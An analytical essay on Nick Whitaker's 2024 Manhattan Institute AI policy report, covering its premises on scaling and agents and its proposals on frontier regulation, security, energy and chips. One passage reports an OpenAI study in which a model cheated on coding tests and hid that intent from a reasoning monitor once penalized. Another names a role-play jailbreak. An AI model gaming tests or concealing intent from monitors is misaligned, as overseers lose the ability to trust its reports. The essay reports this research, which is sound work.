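# Nick Whitaker's "A Playbook for AI Policy" (2024): its premises and argument

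## The report and the picture of AI it starts from

*A Playbook for AI Policy*, by Nick Whitaker, is a thirty-page report on artificial intelligence (AI) and American government. The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, published it in July 2024, four months before a presidential election, and Whitaker addressed its recommendations to whichever administration came next. He argues that the federal government should leave most AI alone and focus on the national-security side of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time. He recommends helping American developers stay ahead, protecting their secrets, testing their strongest models, and ensuring that officials can understand the results.

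### Author and moment

Whitaker founded and edits *Works in Progress*, a magazine about science, technology and economics, and earlier held a fellowship in technology and security policy at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, according to the Manhattan Institute's biographical page, *Nick Whitaker*. The report deals with both growth and security. In November 2024, on a podcast of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, he said that growth at the technological frontier depends on new ideas, and that AI systems able to find ideas themselves could become the largest single source of growth. He added that people also use new technology in war, so policymakers cannot look only at the benefits. The host introduced him as chief operating officer of an AI investment fund in the San Francisco Bay Area, a job that the author's note in the July report does not list.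 The job is relevant because an investor in AI has a stake in the expectation of rapid progress.

Washington had no settled approach to AI in mid-2024. By April, Whitaker notes, lawmakers had introduced more than 680 AI bills at state and federal level. President Biden had issued a wide-ranging executive order in October 2023, four senators from both parties had hosted nine "AI Insight forums", and Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues had released a framework for extreme risks. Whitaker thought many efforts to regulate AI were misplaced and too broad. He did not want government to police what chatbots say or add rules for software that merely gets smarter. In August he told City Journal (2024), the Manhattan Institute's magazine, that he had wanted to find a third way between AI-safety advocates and the "accelerationists" who mock them.

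### Two parts and four principles

Part 1 of the report is a primer on AI and the policy questions it raises. Part 2 sets out four principles, each with a list of measures:

- The United States must keep its lead in AI. Whitaker would secure developers against espionage, admit more foreign researchers, speed up the building of power plants, data centres and chip factories, and restrict what adversaries can obtain.
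- It must protect itself against AI-powered threats from hostile states and other groups, through tests of the strongest models, checks on the supply of dangerous materials, and compulsory reporting of incidents.
- It must build state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out its policies. Here he asks for money and staff for federal AI testing, research funding, and common standards for the safety commitments that developers publish.
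- It must protect human integrity and dignity. The measures are few: a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography, disclosure of AI in political advertising, and yearly studies of its effect on jobs.

Whitaker acknowledges a tension in this programme. Leading in AI requires deregulation and fast adoption, but the leading companies could create new dangers or lose their technology to a rival.

Whitaker describes AI as the automation of cognitive labour, much as a flour mill automates grinding and frees the baker for other work. Narrow AI does one kind of task, such as detecting breast cancer or playing chess. Broadly capable AI can do many kinds. The main examples are large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can write code, edit papers or play games. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people at cognitive tasks across domains.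 Whitaker's case for watching the frontier closely depends on four claims about broadly capable AI: that it will keep improving, that nobody knows what a new model can do before testing it, that current methods of controlling it are weak, and that it will soon act on its own for long periods.

### Progress from scaling

The first claim rests on scaling laws. A language model in training repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and its "loss" measures how wrong the predictions are. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper Whitaker cites, found that loss falls smoothly, following a power law, as developers increase the model's size, its data and the computing power used in training. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion, so developers can estimate a model's loss before building it. Whitaker infers that developers can get stronger AI just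 by scaling up further, and that even AGI might arrive without a fundamental breakthrough.

Whitaker's main evidence is a table of exam results for two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). From the older model to the newer, scores rose from the 10th percentile of human test-takers to the 90th on the bar exam, from the 40th to the 88th on the law-school admission test, and from the 3rd to the 51st in advanced calculus. The average gain across the table's ten exams is 48 percentile points. In an endnote, he adds the example of Bryan Caplan, an economist with a near-perfect betting record. After giving GPT-3.5 a D, Caplan bet against any AI getting top marks on his exams, but GPT-4 got an A within about three months. Whitaker also cites surveys in which AI researchers shortened their forecasts, statements by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that they planned for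 AGI or something like it before 2030, and a rumoured $100 billion supercomputer.

This evidence is uneven. The exam table shows that models improved, but it gives no figures for size, data or computing power, so it cannot show that scaling was the cause. Large investments show what companies believed. In an endnote, Whitaker concedes that scaling laws predict only loss, and that the step from loss to "strength, capabilities, and intelligence" is less certain. In another, he allows that the trend could break, that data could run short, or that larger models could stop paying for themselves. He is more confident in the main text, where he expects the next five years to bring a leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, roughly the distance from a smart high-school student to a leading professor.

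Results in mathematics are one way to check the forecast. Whitaker's example from January 2024 was AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems, a gold-medal score. The forecast of progress has been more accurate than the explanation for it. Since 2024, developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and on letting models work longer on each problem. Whitaker mentioned both, but his argument starts from scaling up model size and data.

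### Abilities unknown until tested

Loss is an average over an enormous amount of text, so a developer cannot tell from it whether the next model will be able to write a convincing phishing e-mail or help with a weapon. Whitaker says that perhaps the key fact about broadly capable systems is that nobody, including the people who build them, knows exactly what a new one can do until someone tries it. His example is GPT-4, which turned out to play chess much better than anyone had anticipated. He therefore stresses evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, including whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Before the release of GPT-4, for instance, the non-profit now called METR piloted tests of whether models could write phishing e-mails, hire people to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and copy themselves without help.

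This claim is hard to reconcile with the one about progress, since it would imply that scaling curves cannot predict the arrival of a professor-level model or a capable agent either. Only Whitaker's endnote on loss offers a way to reconcile them, which is that general strength is roughly predictable but particular abilities are not. That distinction is enough to justify testing, but it gives weaker support to a forecast with a specific date.

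Whitaker's exam table fits the picture of uneven ability. GPT-3.5 scored at almost the same level in chemistry (34th percentile) and the US Biology Olympiad (32nd). GPT-4 reached the 80th percentile in chemistry and the 99th in the Biology Olympiad, but was still only average in advanced calculus. Finding those gaps required testing the model in each subject, because no single measure of overall strength would have revealed them.

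### Control by human feedback

Developers in 2024 shaped a model's behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People grade the model's answers against stated goals, such as following instructions or being harmless, and training then pushes the model towards the kinds of answers that earned high grades. Whitaker lists the method's weaknesses. Users can get round the safeguards with "jailbreaks", such as asking the model to play a grandmother telling a bedtime story that includes a recipe for cyanide. Anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply train the safeguards away. Researchers also could not yet explain why a model gives a particular answer.

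Whitaker worries more about systems that are more capable than the people grading them. A person who cannot follow a piece of work cannot grade it reliably, so the training rewards whatever looks good. He states this problem with varying confidence. In one passage he writes that "many researchers" expect current methods to fail, and cites a 2023 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues on the limits of human feedback. On the next page he writes that the methods are "widely acknowledged to break down for superhuman models", but cites no source. He names possible remedies, including scalable oversight, in which one AI helps people judge another, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a set of written principles. Separately, he worries that a system that learns by trial and error may pick up behaviour that nobody intended.

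A 2025 experiment supports that second worry. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned during training to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. When they penalised written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model mostly learned to leave the intention out and went on cheating. Human feedback does work where people can judge the answers. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), which Whitaker cites, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger that had not been.

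The prediction of outright failure is harder to judge because it depends on whether something other than a person can grade a model's work. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, however long the proof is. But no such checker exists for most of what governments worry about, such as whether a model's advice is honest or its plan is safe.

### Agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps instead of answering one question. Whitaker considered it "very possible" that within five years, by mid-2029, agents would work like remote employees. Given a complex task, they would work on it for weeks, using a computer, writing to other people, drafting, and coding, then deliver the finished job. He relied partly on companies' statements about their own plans and products. OpenAI had made agents a priority, and Cognition Labs said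 that its AI software engineer, Devin, could complete long projects requiring thousands of decisions.

His technical argument is better. He suggests that agents failed in 2024 because small errors accumulate over a long task, and simple arithmetic supports this. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot repair its mistakes, has about a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps and almost no chance of finishing 1,000. At 99.9% accuracy, its chance of finishing 1,000 steps rises to 37%. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes tasks ten times as long feasible, so a seemingly small gain in accuracy can produce a sudden gain in independence. Real agents can notice and fix some of their errors, so these figures are too pessimistic, but lower error rates still make longer tasks feasible.

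In his City Journal interview, Whitaker made a shorter-range forecast that ordinary users might "within one to two years" ask an agent for a program and receive it a few hours later. He admitted that this sounded fanciful, but it came true. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents that can work for weeks like a remote employee have not clearly arrived, but with more than two and a half years left, "very possible" looks like a reasonable estimate.

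### The debt to *Situational Awareness*

A month before Whitaker's report appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed that April, published a 165-page essay online called *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. According to Goldman's (2025) profile of him in the business magazine *Fortune*, he argued from the scaling curves that AGI was close and that governments had not grasped what the United States stood to lose by falling behind. Whitaker cites the essay at three points, for AI exam scores, for a forecast of how much electricity AI training will need, and for the view that most AI companies are easy to hack. His reliance on the essay matters little for the exam scores, which are OpenAI's own numbers, but the essay is his only source for the electricity forecast. On security, Aschenbrenner had both inside knowledge and a grievance. Goldman reports that he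 attributes his dismissal to a memo in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient"; the company denies the connection.

The report shares more with Aschenbrenner than the citations show. He also described agents as remote workers and expected human feedback to fail for systems smarter than people. One AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had packaged ideas already widely accepted inside the leading labs. That makes Whitaker's premises less eccentric than his reliance on a single young author might suggest, but it also means that his sources are not independent. The company heads Whitaker quotes belong to the same small community, and Aschenbrenner had written for *Works in Progress*.

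Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, because he launched a hedge fund built around AGI alongside the essay. The fund gained 47% in the first half of 2025. By August 2026, Fortune's *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (2026) had reported that the fund came under pressure in July and had to exit many of its positions. Neither episode tests the forecasts, because a trader who is right about a technology can still misjudge share prices.

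Whitaker writes in his conclusion that his measures will do little to hamper the industry if AI advances more slowly than predicted. He also defends new power plants because cheap electricity would help manufacturers anyway. This reasoning is persuasive for tests that apply only to the largest models, but less persuasive for the export rules and security standards he wants to place on AI companies. Those would cost companies money and restrict some of what they could publish, even if their models never became weapons.

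## Deciding which AI systems the government should regulate

Whitaker sees most narrow AI as a continuation of ordinary software and would leave it largely unregulated. If narrow systems that give medical, financial or legal advice need regulation, he would rely on the existing rules for those fields. He reserves scrutiny for narrow systems that serve military or intelligence purposes or could become weapons, and for the most advanced broadly capable systems, regardless of their intended use.

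### Why frontier AI counts as a security matter

Unlike a missile manufacturer, a company that trains a language model may not know that it is making a weapon, because a model that learns to write code may also learn to break into computers. Whitaker lists other possible uses: designing weapons, planning attacks, steering drones, spreading propaganda and laundering money. He thinks the main danger is that a new model could spread offensive abilities without its maker knowing or intending it. The government therefore has to judge broadly capable systems by what they can do, because the maker's purpose is a poor guide to risk.

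Whitaker would leave most other complaints about chatbots to the market, because people who dislike one chatbot's politics can choose another, as television viewers choose between channels. He accepts that closer scrutiny might be necessary if courts or public universities use AI in their decisions.

The rule has a gap because it classifies systems, while existing regulators mostly deal with uses. The same broadly capable model can explain a scan, draft a will and recommend a loan. If its medical advice is bad, the harm is unrelated to national security, but the model is not narrow medical software either. The obvious fix is for the medical regulator to handle medical advice from any kind of system. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier* (2025) supports that approach, arguing that agencies should keep their specialist staff and knowledge, although some of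 their older rules may no longer fit the technology.

Others would give much more weight to how AI is used. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers cannot do all of this themselves. This is a good argument for hospitals and banks, which already have supervisors, but it does not help with someone who wants to make a weapon, since no agency supervises that person's work. In such cases, the last chance to intervene may be with the model itself, before its release.

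### The case against broad rules

Whitaker first objects that broader regulation would be needlessly burdensome. Phones, for example, have used AI for photographs and typing for years under a hands-off approach that he considers successful. His argument that a narrow law gives developers the most room to experiment is more persuasive, because nobody can predict which useful products a broad rule would prevent.

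Whitaker gives no estimate of the costs, and he overstates his case when he writes that AI has been part of many technologies "without consequence". In 2020, police in Detroit arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a facial-recognition system wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifter's.

His count of more than 680 bills by April 2024 is also weak evidence of overreach. Curl and Rozenshtein report in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) that state legislators alone introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, but enacted fewer than 150. The two legal scholars complain that the label "AI legislation" covers subjects as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making and rogue AI. A count like Whitaker's therefore mixes measures he opposes with some he recommends.

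### The compute threshold

Whitaker wanted to keep the compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, 10^26 operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication), to identify frontier models. Only models above that threshold would have to undergo evaluations. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25, above which it presumes that a general model poses "systemic risk".

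A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that a model learns) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. About two of the six go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

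That model is above the European threshold and below the American one. It closely resembles the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released with open weights the same month Whitaker's report came out. Its developer would need about two-thirds more parameters and two-thirds more training text to reach 10^26.

Whitaker wanted the training-compute threshold reviewed regularly, to keep the rule from covering ordinary products as computing gets cheaper. If evaluators found that models trained with around 10^27 operations posed too little risk, the threshold should rise to exempt them from compulsory tests.

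Training compute measures the effort that goes into a model, but the model's danger depends on its abilities. Whitaker cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for image recognition every nine months. If language models improved at that rate, after two and a half years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only 10^25. A threshold meant to track a particular dangerous ability therefore has to fall over time, but Whitaker describes only how a threshold would rise to track the frontier.

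The threshold also fits poorly with Whitaker's own sorting rule, under which the government should scrutinize narrow systems that could become weapons. A model that designs proteins or viruses can be far smaller than a frontier language model. Biden's order addressed this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Whitaker does not mention that threshold when he endorses testing "the largest, and only the largest" models.

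Defenders of compute thresholds reply that no other measure is as practical. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and the rule spares universities and small firms. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, calls training compute a workable proxy for the frontier but wants definitions that change over time and focus on capability. The reply succeeds if the threshold is used only to choose which models to test first. New abilities are likely to appear first in the largest models, and testers who find a dangerous one there can look for it later in cheaper systems. But that requires a review that can extend scrutiny to smaller models as well as withdraw it from larger ones.

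Another option is to regulate companies. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a frontier law should cover large AI developers as entities, as American law already does with banks and insurers, because risky products in those fields also change quickly. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, takes up part of this idea. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a "large" tier for developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in qualifying spending, and a "very large" tier with thresholds of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. More efficient training would not free such large companies from their duties, but a small company with a cheap but dangerous model could still escape the heavier duties.

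### Open-weight models and acting too early

A policy of waiting is hardest to defend for open-weight models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards. Whitaker cites researchers who did this to Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Some people concluded that government should stop open releases, directly or by making developers strictly liable for harm.

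In his August 2024 interview with City Journal, Whitaker said he was "highly opposed" to such efforts. He argued that even without safeguards, a model gave a would-be attacker about as much help as Google did, and that society had lived with the internet for twenty years. He said he would think differently if AI became something like a weapon of mass destruction, just as supporters of gun rights do not want nuclear bombs handed out freely.

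The argument sensibly judges a model by how much it adds to what people can already find, especially people who lack the skill to do serious harm without it. But the evidence was thin. For the comparison with web search, Whitaker's report cites only an October 2023 RAND study of biological attacks. In RAND's final results, published in January 2024, teams that planned an attack with a language model and the internet produced plans no more viable than those of teams with the internet alone. This supported Whitaker's argument, but only for the models of 2023.

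Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 have weakened the premise, at least for the best closed models. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biology that July. Leading models have also outscored specialists on written questions about problems in virology laboratories. But in a trial published in early 2026, novices with access to language models from mid-2025 did not complete a set of laboratory tasks significantly more often than novices with only the internet.

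A ban in 2024 would therefore have been premature by Whitaker's standard, but it is no longer safe to assume that the strongest models offer little more help than a web search. Open-weight models trail the strongest closed models by months, so tests of closed models give some warning of what will soon be free to download. Published weights can't be recalled, so the warning is useful only if somebody acts on it before release. Whitaker wanted the government to have the power to restrict such releases if it became necessary.

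His comparison now appears in draft law. Rep. Trahan's office explains that the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's help with a weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". The harm must also reach at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

### Deepfakes, political advertising and jobs

The fourth principle, protecting human integrity and dignity, covers a few harms unrelated to national security. Whitaker argues that nonconsensual pornographic deepfakes should be banned because they have little value, can seriously harm the people they depict, and resemble the "revenge porn" that states already prohibit. Congress largely agreed, and in May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act. The act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of people without their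 consent, including images made with AI, but it does not ban making the images. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

For political advertising, Whitaker proposed disclosure instead of a ban, because ordinary video editing would soon involve AI. Candidates and political action committees would have to declare their use of AI, and the Federal Election Commission would reprimand those who did not. The commission declined to write new rules in September 2024, saying that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whatever technology a campaign used. More than two dozen states have passed their own laws on political deepfakes. Disclosure rules would do little to stop hostile foreigners, and Whitaker told City Journal that he saw no good solution to that problem, since people who ignore American law can also remove watermarks. He said the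 public would have to learn to trust video and audio less.

Whitaker thought AI's effects on jobs were too uncertain to justify intervention, so he only wanted the White House to commission yearly reports on them from its Council of Economic Advisers. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration instead told the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and work. In November 2026, lawmakers of both parties were still only "beginning to examine" the effects on workers, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*.

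### State laws and the missing federal standard

Whitaker closes by predicting that if the federal government acts early, decisively and narrowly, there will be little need for comprehensive frameworks, rules for narrow applications, environmental measures against AI or ideological mandates. Nobody has tested this directly, because the early federal action did not come. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting rule for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

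In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, a frontier AI law, after Congress failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws (law firm Skadden, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, 2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, requires large developers to also publish a plan for managing severe risks, and protects employees who raise concerns. That December, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which also places safety and transparency duties on frontier developers.

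These laws seem much closer to Whitaker's programme than to the frameworks he feared. California adopted his threshold and requires published safety policies and incident reports. States wrote these narrow frontier rules because the federal government did not act, which gives some support to his view that an early national law would have made state laws unnecessary.

A federal programme of weapons tests would have done less to prevent other kinds of law. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, which weapons tests would not have addressed. Colorado did retreat, but under pressure from a court challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any ruling, the governor signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice.

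The coalition for broader regulation in 2026 has similar concerns. The Center for Data Innovation, which opposes it, describes it as made up of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who worry about jobs, children, the environment and corporate power. It expects them to favour moratoriums on data centres, pauses in AI development and limits on children's access. Whitaker proposes yearly studies on jobs and nothing on children, so his narrow programme would hardly have satisfied them. His prediction holds for laws about frontier risks but not for most of the others on his list.

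He also says nothing about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Without it, a state may still legislate even if Washington has already acted. The Trump administration tried to fill this gap without a statute, as the trade publication Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out:

- In December 2025, an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money.
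- In March 2026, the White House published a framework seeking a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws like Colorado's.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has argued at each step that the president and the commission lack the authority to cancel state laws. EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The federal government can ask a court to strike one down, but a lasting national standard would need an act of Congress.

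Bills in Congress have moved towards a compromise. A June 2026 House draft combined duties for large frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper judged in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could displace three existing state laws on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, would block new state duties on developers only in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate those who deploy or use AI. In November one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, went further and proposed "floor preemption", under which a state could keep any law more protective than the federal one.

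That proposal divides people who otherwise agree on the need for a federal law. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework is worthwhile only if it replaces the patchwork of state rules, and a floor would leave much of that patchwork in place. Arnold and Amdur (2026) come closest to Whitaker's position in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, where they argue that Congress, not the states, should take decisive action because AI is central to national security and foreign relations. Their argument is strongest for weapons risks, since a dangerous model does not stay in one state and states cannot easily test for threats that involve classified knowledge. It is much weaker for hiring, lending or the protection of children, which states have long regulated.

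Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but any bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the threat of a veto to favour a light-touch law. If so, Congress may pass something close to the narrow statute Whitaker wanted, but more than two years after he called for early action and after several states have enacted their own laws.

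## Keeping an American lead in AI

Whitaker wants frontier rules to stay narrow partly because he thinks the United States must not fall behind. He writes that AI will probably become the "single key military technology". He argues that autonomous weapons would let a country field a larger force with the same number of soldiers, and that AI systems could do the work of top generals and help design new weapons. He also fears that authoritarian governments would use advanced AI to watch and control their own people, and he concludes that no responsible approach to AI "allows our adversaries to win".

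On the Center for AI Policy podcast in November 2024, Whitaker gave two more reasons for keeping the lead. The leading country can largely set the terms on which others use the technology. It also has more time to make AI safe, whereas a country in a close race with China might neglect controlling its own systems.

These reasons call for leads of different sizes. A few months might be enough to field a new cyberweapon first, but a lead meant to allow time for safety work has to last as long as that work takes, and setting the world's rules could require a lead that rivals can never close. Whitaker never says how large the American lead is or how large it must be. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) raises the same issue with a later advocate of a lead, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei. He asks which capabilities the lead should cover, how large it should be, how long it should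 last, and why models should count for more than manufacturing, energy or alliances.

### The size of the lead

Whitaker's evidence for an American lead in July 2024 was that the three most advanced models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were all American. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

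Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). In September, the Associated Press article *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described China as closing the gap. Two months later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models might be up to nine months behind. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up, and a gap that moves between four and fourteen months will be reported as growing at some times and shrinking at others.

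The American lead can be even shorter over countries with no AI industry of their own, because any state with enough computers to run an open-weight model can download one. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average.

### Secrets, weights and chips

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a developer train a better model with the same computing power. Whitaker thinks protecting them would hold back rivals more than the existing controls on chips do. He argues that better chips give a developer a marginal advantage, but that two years of stolen methods "could easily lead to order-of-magnitude model improvements" at no extra cost. In an endnote, he also ranks secrets above model weights. A thief with the weights can run the model but do little to improve it, whereas the methods would let the thief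 train stronger models later.

His nine-month halving time for image recognition does not quite support the claim. Over two years the saving in computing power is:

2^(24/9) ≈ 6.3

A tenfold saving would take two and a half years. Language models may have improved slightly faster. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, with a wide margin of error, that the computing power they needed halved about every eight months, which is an eightfold saving over two years. Under scaling laws, even a tenfold saving in computing power leads to a fairly small cut in loss, so it does not make a model ten times better.

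The two-year assumption matters more than the rounding, because a thief gains only from methods he does not already have. If Chinese developers' methods were seven months behind, stealing the difference would be equivalent to multiplying their computing power by about 1.7 (2^(7/9)). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. By those estimates, chips are far from marginal. Whitaker's ranking could still turn out right if the stock of secrets grows. He told City Journal that the labs had published most of their research until 2022, and that he expected their methods to diverge from then on.

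By November 2024, Whitaker was emphasizing the theft of model weights. He said on the Center for AI Policy podcast that a thief who gets them has stolen "an entire AI system", and he called lab security the top priority for the coming year. He recalled that Google DeepMind had rated its own defences below the second level of RAND's scale, which he took to mean that ordinary hacker groups could get in. The two rankings apply to different thieves. North Korea or a criminal gang wants a working system and could not train one, while a Chinese lab wants to build the next one. The endnote's argument also weakens as models improve, because a stolen model that can do AI research can help its new owner make a better one.

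Whitaker wants the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, to require AI companies with militarily important systems to meet at least NIST's standard for protecting sensitive unclassified information. He rejects the stricter rules for arms makers, which allow only "US persons" to work on a controlled technology, because the labs depend on foreign researchers. On the podcast he described security rising in stages, from the NIST standard to the precautions submarine builders take, and then to security tighter than that of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated.

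Whitaker's example of the danger of theft is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer arrested in March 2024 on charges of stealing more than 500 confidential files. Whitaker told City Journal that Ding pasted company documents into Apple Notes and saved them as PDFs. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026. The case supports tighter controls on staff, though Whitaker suspects that hacking may be the greater threat.

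### Researchers from abroad

Whitaker says research talent may be the country's largest single advantage. He reports that about two-thirds of doctoral students in AI and machine learning at American universities come from abroad. Of these, 90% take a job in the United States after graduating and 80% are still there five years later. The obstacle is getting a green card, which gives permanent residence. The two main categories for highly skilled workers each offer roughly 40,000 places a year, including places for spouses and children, and people born in any one country may take no more than 7% of them. Whitaker says that in 2023 an Indian applicant with an advanced degree faced a projected wait of 150 years.

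Whitaker's sources are older than his wording suggests. The 150-year projection comes from a June 2018 Cato Institute article, and the evidence that graduates had "recently" become more likely to leave is from 2019. The cap had not changed, so the obstacle was real, but the figures are weak evidence of conditions after ChatGPT made AI researchers far more valuable.

Whitaker asks Congress to exempt people in critical technologies from the green-card caps and their employers from the cap on H-1B work visas, and to require that residence applications be processed within 45 days. Applicants from adversary countries would undergo thorough security vetting. But the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 offered nothing on skilled immigration, and that September the president imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. A large lab can pay such a fee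 for a star researcher more easily than a university or a start-up can.

### Electricity and the bargain with the labs

Whitaker's power forecast takes 10 megawatts as the constant power needed to train a leading model in 2022 and multiplies it by ten every two years:

power = 10 MW × 10^((year − 2022) / 2)

That gives 100 megawatts in 2024, 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 gigawatts in 2030. He compares the last figure to 25% of current American energy production. It is closer to 21%, and only of electricity production, since American power stations generate about 480 gigawatts on average.

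Whitaker's forecast for 2026 was close, at least for the size of sites. OpenAI in Texas, Anthropic's partner Amazon in Indiana, Meta in Ohio and xAI in Memphis all planned data centres of about a gigawatt for that year. Elon Musk announced in January that xAI's site had become the first gigawatt training cluster, although Epoch AI judged from its cooling equipment that it could not yet run at close to that power. Whitaker was forecasting the power of a single training run, and a site's capacity is an upper limit on that, since the site can also serve customers or run several experiments at once. His forecasts for later years look too high. In August 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030, between a twenty-fifth and a sixth of his figure.

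To meet the demand, Whitaker would deregulate every source of energy, with shale as the quick option. He cites American petroleum output, which grew by 7.9% a year from 2009 to 2019. Petroleum is the wrong example, because oil generates less than 1% of the country's electricity, though natural gas from shale generates a great deal. Even at 7.9% a year, output takes nine years to double. Deregulation could supply a more modest expansion, but no fuel could keep pace with a tenfold rise every two years.

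In summer 2024, AI companies were considering data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, where power was easier to get but some prospective partners had ties to the Chinese government. In an interview with City Journal that summer, Whitaker proposed an "energy compromise" in which Washington would reform permitting and open federal land to power projects, and the labs would in return take the national-security implications of their work seriously. The proposal is clever because it gives the companies something they badly want in exchange for security they might otherwise put off.

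Washington eventually gave AI companies their half of the bargain but asked for little in return. In January 2025, President Biden offered federal sites for large AI data centres, with security conditions. In July, President Trump replaced that order with one that sped up permitting and made no comparable demands on the labs. His administration had also backed a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the kind of project Whitaker hoped cheap American power would make unnecessary.

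### Chip factories

The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidises chip production in the United States, because factories in Taiwan make most advanced processors. Federal money triggers an environmental review, which Whitaker says could delay a factory by two years or more. He wanted Congress to exempt the projects from this review, aim the grants at state-of-the-art AI chips, and remove the act's diversity provisions. One provision he lists creates a chief diversity officer at the National Science Foundation, a post with no obvious effect on the speed of factory construction.

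Congress quickly accepted the main point, passing a law that Biden signed in October 2024 to exempt many subsidised projects from the review. A year later TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, produced the first wafer for Nvidia's newest AI chips in Arizona. It still had to send such wafers to Taiwan for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, so the United States remained exposed to a crisis there. Whitaker had asked for packaging subsidies as well.

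### Chip controls and smuggling

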